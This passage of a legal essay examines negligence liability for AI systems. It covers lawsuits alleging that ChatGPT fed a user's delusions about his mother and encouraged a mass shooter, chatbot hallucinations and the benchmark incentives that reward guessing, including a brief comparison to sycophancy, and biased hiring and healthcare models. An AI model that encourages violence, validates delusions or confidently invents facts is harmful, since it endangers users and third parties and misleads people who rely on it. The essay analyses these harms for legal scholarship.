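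The separation could matter a great deal at trial. A jury might find suicide foreseeable but regard a killing as Soelberg's own crime. But OpenAI cannot argue that Adams misused ChatGPT or accepted its terms, because the claim does not depend on her having used it. She also had no chance to act on a warning addressed to users. If ChatGPT did tell a delusional man that his mother was trying to kill him, violence against her was one of the more predictable results.

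### Does OpenAI have to control its users?

OpenAI's defence that it owed no duty to control a user is central to a case about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. It argued that it had no way of knowing about his plan and no legal obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

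The law generally does not require people to control strangers or to warn their potential victims, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is dangerous may have to protect the intended victim. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no comparable professional relationship with them, so a court may well refuse to extend that exception to ChatGPT.

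Conway's ruling in *Garcia* suggests a way around the problem. She accepted that Character Technologies had no custody of Sewell but still found a duty, because the company had created a risk it could control. Florida's rule concerns general danger, so the widow may not have to show that OpenAI knew about this particular gunman. But nearly every source of information creates some general risk that a criminal will use it, and a court would have to keep the rule from covering libraries and search engines. The widow's case is much stronger if ChatGPT encouraged the attack or helped to adapt the plan than if it repeated facts anyone could look up.

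In October she replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Her emphasis on conduct also helps her argue that OpenAI owed a duty of care. Requiring OpenAI to report dangerous users would mean monitoring private conversations on a vast scale, with many false alarms, and might deter people in distress from talking at all. It is a much smaller demand that OpenAI take reasonable care that its own model does not help someone plan a shooting, and a court could accept that duty even if it rejected a duty to report.

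## When a chatbot states a falsehood, who was careless?

A chatbot can also do harm by getting a fact wrong. ChatGPT invented a fraud accusation against a radio host, and an airline's chatbot offered a passenger a refund that the airline did not give. AI researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. The fault might lie with the developer that trained the model, the business that offered it to customers (the deployer) or the person who believed it. Of the two best-known rulings, one went against a deployer and the other was in favour of a developer.

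### Why chatbots guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has little to go on if it has seen that birthday only once or never. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. This holds even if every sentence in the text is true, so careful data selection alone cannot solve the problem.

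In the second stage, the developer could train the model to admit what it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers compete on such tests, and a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Test scores are a bad proxy for usefulness, much as users' approval was in the case of sycophancy.

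Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, tell the model what it is, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, but its own formula gives 3.)

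Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 of them and a 30% chance on each of the other 40.

| Invented example | Answers everything | Answers only above 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 69 | 57 |
| Wrong | 31 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 69 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −24 | 48 |

Answering cautiously produces 12 fewer right answers and 28 fewer wrong ones. Someone doing a quiz might accept the extra errors to get the extra right answers, but a patient asking about a dose would not. Kalai and colleagues concede that no general test can set a penalty that matches real harm, because the harm depends on the application and the user. A deployer usually knows more about both than the developer does, which is a reason to expect some care from deployers as well as developers.

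### Was a safer design available?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" using only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. A model that gets 80% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59% therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions.

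In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%. Someone injured by a false answer from ChatGPT could point to Google's models as proof that a developer can build a chatbot that rarely guesses.

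OpenAI would reply that a more cautious model gives fewer correct answers. The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of questions right. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, more than half of those it doesn't answer correctly. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Gemini 4 Carbon answers at least 45% correctly, so the gap between the two models could be as large as 34 percentage points. But the models also differ in how much factual knowledge they contain, so the gap would not measure how many correct answers are lost through caution.

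OpenAI's models provide better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. But Astra was also stronger in other ways, and might have gained more than four points if it had guessed as freely as Sol. The cleanest comparison would vary only the threshold of one model and count the right and wrong answers. OpenAI could do that easily, and a plaintiff could ask a court to make it hand over the results.

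The excuse that rankings reward guessing is also getting weaker. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of a model's overall score and avoiding hallucinations a separate 5%. That still favours knowledge, but a developer can now make a model more honest without losing its whole position in the rankings.

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to a page explaining that the airline did not give the reduction retroactively, according to the law firm Lerners, but Moffatt did not read that page. Air Canada refused the claim.

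In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly making a false statement to someone who is owed care, reasonably relies on the statement and suffers a loss as a result. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal held the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

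Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal rejected that argument. A passage quoted in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, shows that the airline also tried to rely on its contract with Moffatt but did not supply the relevant terms.

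The result seems right, because the precaution was easy. Air Canada wrote the fare policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. The correct page was one click away, but a customer has no obvious reason to trust one part of an airline's website over another. Still, the decision binds no other court, and the airline defended itself poorly. Moffatt also used the chatbot in the month that OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older kind of program that selects from prepared answers. The case is good authority for making businesses check what their chatbots tell customers, but it is little guide to how a developer should train a language model.

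### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of defrauding the group and embezzling its money, according to the ABA Journal. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

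One was the meaning of the output. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that Cason thought a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output that way. The journalist had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information", a phrase that MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes from the order.

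Fault was another issue. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn argued that the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and works hard to warn users about them. Walters replied that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, but he offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. Cason found that Walters had not shown ordinary negligence, so he could not show the more serious fault a public figure has to prove, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

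The last ground was damage. Walters admitted under questioning that the summary had not harmed him and that he was not seeking damages. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI to correct the output.

Only the ruling on fault concerns how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, and it depended on what Walters failed to prove. A later plaintiff could fill that gap by offering Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule as a precaution and the Artificial Analysis results as evidence that it is feasible. In Judge Hand's view a whole industry can be careless, so OpenAI's claim to lead its industry was never a complete answer, and by November 2026 that claim was hard to make on this measure. But a court would judge OpenAI by what was practical when it released the version that produced the falsehood, and none of this evidence existed in 2023.

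### What disclaimers do

Walters called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a rumour after admitting that it may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). His complaint is fair because, although a disclaimer may show that a user was unreasonable to rely on an answer, the person the answer accuses of fraud never saw the disclaimer or agreed to anything.

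Unlike an "I don't know", a general disclaimer does not show which answers are doubtful. A disclaimer protected OpenAI partly because the reader was a journalist with the means to check, unlike a customer who glances at a search result.

Some users should check what a chatbot tells them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, and that one order penalised lawyers more than $110,000. Lawyers owe their clients and the court a duty to verify their citations, and looking up a case takes a few minutes. Their carelessness does not excuse a developer whose model invents cases, but it may reduce what the developer owes them.

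### Why public figures must prove more than negligence

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials suing for defamation over their official conduct must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Lawyers call this fault "actual malice", though it does not require ill will. It also differs from the malice that California requires for punitive damages.

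The Court reasoned that people who argue about public affairs inevitably make some errors. If they had to pay for every careless mistake, they would hold back true criticism as well. Public figures can also answer a falsehood more easily than private people can. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may let private plaintiffs win compensation by proving negligence.

The rule suits a newspaper, where somebody has read the story and either doubted it or didn't, but it fits a chatbot badly. Although OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would get some things wrong, nobody at the company had seen the sentence about Walters, let alone doubted it. A public figure is therefore likely to lose unless the company learned of the particular falsehood and failed to act. The activist Robby Starbuck tried this argument against Meta in 2025, alleging that its chatbot continued to link him to the January 2021 attack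 on the US Capitol after he had complained. Meta settled that August, so no court decided whether his complaint was enough.

### False search summaries

Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google is a stronger test of negligence. The Minnesota solar contractor sued in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Former customers said they had cancelled contracts after finding such claims through Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

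Wolf River doesn't face most of the problems Walters did. It alleges a large loss, and its customers evidently believed what they read. If the court treats it as a private figure, it can win compensation by proving negligence. It would still have to show what Google should have done, such as requiring the software to find a court record before stating that a named company faces a lawsuit. In January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. The ruling did not address whether Google had been careless.

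Two publishers in Munich won a preliminary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, wrongly linked them to scams. A regional court held Google directly responsible for the summaries on 28 May 2026 and ordered it not to repeat the claims, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google said it would appeal (Security Management). German courts can forbid a false statement without finding anyone at fault, so the ruling does not establish that Google designed the summaries carelessly.

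### Wrong medical advice

False medical advice can cause bodily injury, the kind of harm for which courts most readily recognise a duty of care. In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. Anyone suing over such an injury would need the conversation to show whether the chatbot suggested eating bromide, since it may only have said, correctly, that bromide can be a substitute in cleaning products.

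A developer would probably cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because Putnam published what its authors had written, whereas a chatbot's developer trains the system that composes the advice and can test it on thousands of medical questions. Unlike a book, a chatbot can also ask why someone wants to replace salt. If a developer promotes its product for health questions, a notice telling users to see a doctor should count for less, since the company has encouraged them to rely on the chatbot.

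### A duty to tell the truth

Negligence law compensates people who can prove that a falsehood harmed them. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) is about "careless speech", whose harm is cumulative and may have no identifiable victim. A slightly wrong account of a historical event does its reader no harm, but millions of such answers could leave the public knowing less, and no one could sue over that, however careless the developer had been.

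Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a legal duty on developers to build models that produce truthful output. According to the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), developers would have to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output.

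Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answer is accurate, and a developer can train the model to decline when those signals are weak. The objection that a model cannot meet the duty therefore goes too far, as does the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How to ensure AI tells you the truth*, which describes AI as "unable to determine the truthfulness of its output" because it works by prediction.

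They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A duty never to state a falsehood would therefore amount to strict liability, and developers might meet it by making chatbots refuse to answer most questions.

The most serious objection is that someone would have to decide what is true. Wachter speaks of "public governance of truth" in language models, and a government could abuse that power where its own conduct is in dispute. The danger is much smaller if the duty covers only how a model handles uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different confidence thresholds. An auditor could give a model questions with settled answers, tell it to answer only when it is more than 90% confident,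 and check whether at least 90% of its answers are right.

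## Is biased output negligence, discrimination or neither?

A model can disadvantage people even if nothing it outputs is false, as the hospital model trained on past spending does. A court could treat that as negligence, as unlawful discrimination, or as a bad outcome for which nobody is liable. Much depends on how the bias got into the model and how easily the developer could have found it.

### Where the bias comes from

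A model learns least about the people who appear least often in its training data. Suppose 95% of the faces in a recognition system's training data are white, and the system correctly identifies 99% of white faces but only 80% of others. On a test with the same mix of faces, its overall accuracy is 98%, so a developer who looks only at the average will think it works well.

More data will not help if the labels, the answers the model learns to predict, record past prejudice. A hiring model trained on managers' old decisions or ratings will copy the managers' preferences. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, recounts how Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a workforce with too few women. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or named either of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected this but could not be sure that the tool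 wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and abandoned it. Women were both scarce in the data and less often hired, so under-sampling and prejudiced labels can be hard to separate.

A badly chosen proxy can cause bias even if every record is accurate, as happened with a real model much like the hospital example.

### The model that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The model predicted each patient's medical costs without using race. The hospital automatically picked out patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider those in the top 45%.

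At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably due to poorer access to care and worse treatment by doctors.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. The researchers simulated a ranking without this bias by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%, a well-known figure that comes from an idealised simulation rather than a trained model. When the researchers trained new models on different labels, the change was smaller but still large.

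| What the new model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The data and training process were the same, and the algorithm still did not use race.

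This is very strong evidence of a reasonable alternative design. It is harder to say that the manufacturer was careless to use cost as a measure of need. Other developers used it too, an actuaries' report judged the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted it, and this model predicted it about equally well for both races. But the programme was meant to find people who needed care, and the manufacturer could have compared scores with illness, as the researchers did. Since October 2019, developers who use cost to measure need without making that comparison have had very little excuse.

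### Bias in language models

Developers cannot always predict the direction of a bias from history. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether to interview job candidates whose résumés suggested different races and genders. Earlier research had found that telling a model to avoid bias could work, but this stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

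Newer models have replaced the ones in that audit, so its figures may not describe any hiring tool on sale in December 2026, but its lesson about testing still applies. A developer who looked only for historical prejudices, or tested with bare résumés and no employer's instructions, would have missed the problem. Editing how the models represent race and gender internally reduced the gaps to below 2.5%, but an employer that rents a closed model cannot do that itself.

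### Treatment and impact

American employment law divides discrimination into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and the plaintiff has to prove intent. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or system disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that a disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less effect on the group. For the first step, federal guidelines offer the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be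 at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 50% of male applicants, it should interview at least 40% of female applicants.

Neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact is ordinary negligence. Disparate treatment requires intent, and a developer that unknowingly trains on prejudiced labels does not intend to discriminate. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable however carefully it tested. *The Invisible Ban* describes disparate impact as strict liability and argues that employment law lacks a counterpart to negligence. The comparison with strict liability is a little too strong, since an employer can defend a harmful practice by showing that the business needs it. The last step of a disparate impact case, deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative was available, also looks very much like the search for a reasonable alternative design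 in product liability.

The classification affects what a plaintiff can recover. Under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, victims of disparate impact can get back pay, but damages for distress and punitive damages require intentional discrimination. Disparate impact plaintiffs also usually lose. Páez cites research that found success rates of 19.2% in appeals and 25.1% in trial courts, in samples of cases from the 1980s to the early 2000s.

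### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed the disparate-impact claims, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). The court accepted an "agency" theory, under which a software vendor can be liable if employers have delegated part of the selection of applicants to it. The theory matters because the vendor, not the employer, usually trains the model and can test it.

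In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let Mobley bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeal courts elsewhere have held (HR Dive). Lin rejected that argument in March but trimmed some of the state-law and disability claims, according to Appalach AI's *Workday AI Hiring Class Action*.

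The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said the three features in dispute came from two companies, were trained on different data and worked differently for each customer. The hearing is on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

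Workday's point about its customers' settings is serious. If each employer configured the software differently, a disparity at one company is little evidence of one at another, and a plaintiff needs a specific practice to challenge. But a default that Workday supplied to every customer could be such a practice. Few applicants could afford to prove a disparity statistically on their own, so the ruling on group claims may matter more than any ruling on the law.

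The plaintiffs will have little federal help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, backed Mobley early in the case. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate disparate impact from their enforcement of civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order cannot repeal the disparate-impact rules that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still use them. The EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI anyway, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Employers have lost more practical help, because the agency also deleted its guidance on how to check hiring software for adverse impact.

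### The case for a negligence standard

Long before AI hiring tools existed, the law professor David Oppenheimer proposed a middle course in *Negligent Discrimination* (1993). He argued that employers have a duty to take reasonable care to protect applicants and workers from discrimination. In his view, an employer breaches that duty if it could have used a less discriminatory practice without sacrificing its legitimate interests, and its liability depends on what it knew or should have known.

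Páez applies this to algorithms. He argues that by 2021 so many hiring tools had shown bias that discrimination had become foreseeable "by default", and that checking for it should be part of an employer's duty of care. He would have the employer prove what it did to avoid bias, so the applicant would only need to show that it took no precautions. Employers would provide evidence by publishing reports on each model's purpose, data, performance, uses and past failures. He compares a discarded hiring model to a failed drug trial, because others repeat the mistake if nobody publishes the result. The public learned about Amazon's tool only because someone inside the company told Reuters.

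Shifting the burden makes sense because the employer or its vendor has the data, while a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection. But Páez goes too far when he says that *most* algorithmic hiring practices are discriminatory, since his evidence is a handful of examples that researchers and journalists had reason to publicise. He also says that harm becomes unforeseeable once an employer has taken precautions. But a company whose test reveals bias can foresee the harm better than before, and its response affects whether "negligence" is still an adequate description.

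Páez also worries that nobody can foresee a black box's errors without understanding their causes, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity just by comparing scores with patients' health.

Negligence claims would help some victims much more than others. Rejected job applicants can already use disparate-impact law, which does not require them to prove carelessness. Patients have weaker protection because the US Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers federally funded programmes. A negligence claim might therefore be more useful than a discrimination claim to a patient who became seriously ill after a biased model denied them extra care.

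### Whose definition of fairness?

Before a jury can call a model carelessly unfair, it has to know what fairness requires. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants the model selects | 50 | 20 |
| Selected applicants who are suitable | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Suitable applicants the model misses | 10 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
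| Unsuitable applicants the model selects | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The candidates the model selects are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and it misses the same proportion of suitable candidates in each. Yet it selects group B at only two fifths of group A's rate, far below the four-fifths guideline, and an unsuitable member of group A is four times as likely to be selected as an unsuitable member of group B. When the proportion of suitable candidates differs between groups, no realistic model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. That difference may be false if "suitable" only means similar to people a prejudiced manager once favoured.

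Nachbar, in *Algorithms Are Running Foul of Anti-Discrimination Law*, objects that the law does not authorise designers to impose their own idea of racially fair outcomes. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) similarly argues that legal rules constrain a system and are not a quantity for engineers to maximise. Developers also face what Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls a paradox, because they must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but must consider them to avoid disparate impact.

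These objections are strong against a duty to produce equal outcomes, but much weaker against a duty to check for bias. A developer can use race to test a model without using race to score anyone, which is how the health model's manufacturer reduced the bias. That case also didn't require anyone to choose between theories of fairness, because the programme existed to help the sickest patients and the model failed by that standard. Hiring is more difficult because employers disagree about what makes a good employee, so a jury should be slower to call the choice of one reasonable definition careless.

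### Lost wages

Most victims of a biased hiring tool lose only money. Courts are reluctant to find a duty of care for such losses because they fear liability out of proportion to the fault. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make careless accountants liable to every lender who relied on their figures, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". One fault in Workday's software could affect applicants at any of its 11,500 customers.

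California makes exceptions, as in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work on the building had lost it business, although the two had no contract. The court considered, among other things, whether the work was meant to affect the plaintiff and how foreseeable the loss was. An applicant could argue that screening software is meant to affect applicants. But the restaurant was one identifiable tenant, and a court could easily distinguish it from millions of applicants who might not have been hired anyway. Unless legislators create a new claim, disparate impact is the better route for most applicants.

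### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

In May 2024 Colorado's legislature tried to put a duty of care into statute. Its AI Act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, and users to assess their systems' impact. Only the attorney general could have enforced the act, so it would not have given a rejected applicant a claim for damages.

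The act never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. The attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation. The repeal is therefore evidence of political resistance to the duty, but it does not show how the duty would have worked in practice.

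DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The law also drops the impact assessments and concentrates on notice, records and human review where software "materially influences" an important decision. Human review is a doubtful substitute for testing. Doctors reviewed the health model's suggestions, but Black patients still made up only 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random from patients with similar scores.

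Enforcement may be lenient at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, reports that the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. During that period, a company that was merely careless would face little risk of enforcement.

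New York City has gone further by requiring employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But in December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one that broke the rules, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations.

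### Bridges and the duty to ask

A British court has enforced a duty to investigate bias without proof that bias existed. South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to look for people on watchlists, and Edward Bridges, who had been near the cameras twice, challenged the practice. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased.

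The lower court had seen no firm evidence that the software discriminated. The Court of Appeal replied that this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty is meant to stop an authority overlooking such information. The police had to take reasonable steps to find out what they didn't know, though the duty "does not require the impossible".

A police officer reviewed 290 facial recognition alerts and saw no bias. Of the 208 false ones, 98.5% concerned people he classed as "white north European", leaving about three people of other ethnicities. Whether that shows bias depends on how many people of other ethnicities the cameras scanned. Suppose 50,000 people walked past. If 250 of them belonged to other ethnicities, their false alarm rate was 1.2%, about three times the rate for everyone else. If 2,500 did, it was 0.12%, less than a third of the rate for everyone else. The police had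 deleted the data on people who triggered no alert, so the officer could not tell which was closer to the truth. The police could have tested the software separately on a suitable set of faces.

The manufacturer would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but said it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty. It also said that having officers check each match before acting was not enough, since people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

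*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the Bridges case as a decision about who should have to test a government's algorithm. It was sensible to put that burden on the police, because they could refuse to buy software that its maker would not let anyone examine. A private employer or hospital has the same bargaining power, but the British duty covers only public bodies and others carrying out public functions. Bridges also had less to prove than a negligence claimant would. He did not have to show that the software had misidentified anyone, whereas a person suing in negligence over a wrongful stop would have to prove that a proper test would have revealed the fault and prevented the stop.

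## Is it still negligence if the company knew?

South Wales Police were at fault for what they had failed to find out. Many of the plaintiffs suing Meta and OpenAI make the more serious accusation that the company already knew of the danger and carried on. Adam Raine's parents, for example, amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. In February 2026 a Delaware judge held that the complaints against Meta described no accident, and a month later the K.G.M. jury found Meta negligent. Both decisions can be right, because several different facts can lead people to call a company's conduct "intentional".

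### Four facts about a company

Suppose a video platform turns on autoplay by default for teenagers.

| The company... | In this example | What the fact shows |
|---|---|---|
| chose the design | Engineers set autoplay to "on" | The feature was no slip |
| wanted engagement | Managers hoped teenagers would watch for longer | A reason to take risks |
| foresaw harm | Researchers warned that some teenagers would lose sleep | Possible negligence or recklessness, or intent if the harm was nearly certain |
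| wanted harm | Managers hoped teenagers would lose sleep | Intent |

Neither choosing a design nor wanting engagement is wrong in itself. A novelist chooses every word and hopes readers will stay up late to finish the book. Critics who call a feed "intentionally addictive" often prove only that a company chose a feature and wanted people to use the feed more.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff tests whether someone wanted a result by asking whether they would have counted their action as a failure without it. If teenagers watched for an extra hour and slept just as well, the platform's managers would not count that as a failure, so by this test they did not want the lost sleep. But an hour of viewing at two in the morning on a school night is an hour of lost sleep, so managers who aim for that hour can hardly call the lost sleep a remote side effect. They could more plausibly say this of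 depression, which may follow months later or not at all and has many other causes.

### Knowing that somebody will be hurt

Tort law deals with side effects like the lost sleep through the substantial-certainty test. Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person intends a result if they act to produce it or act "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". Most intentional torts do not require intent to cause the particular injury that followed, according to a casebook from the legal textbook publisher CALI that reprints the section.

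The test is easy to apply to one boy moving one chair, as in *Garratt v. Dailey*. It is much harder to apply to a company with millions of users. If each of n users independently has a probability p of injury, the probability that a design injures at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here are the results for an invented risk of 1 in 100,000.

| Users | Expected injuries | Probability of at least one injury |
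|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 100 | Over 99.99% |

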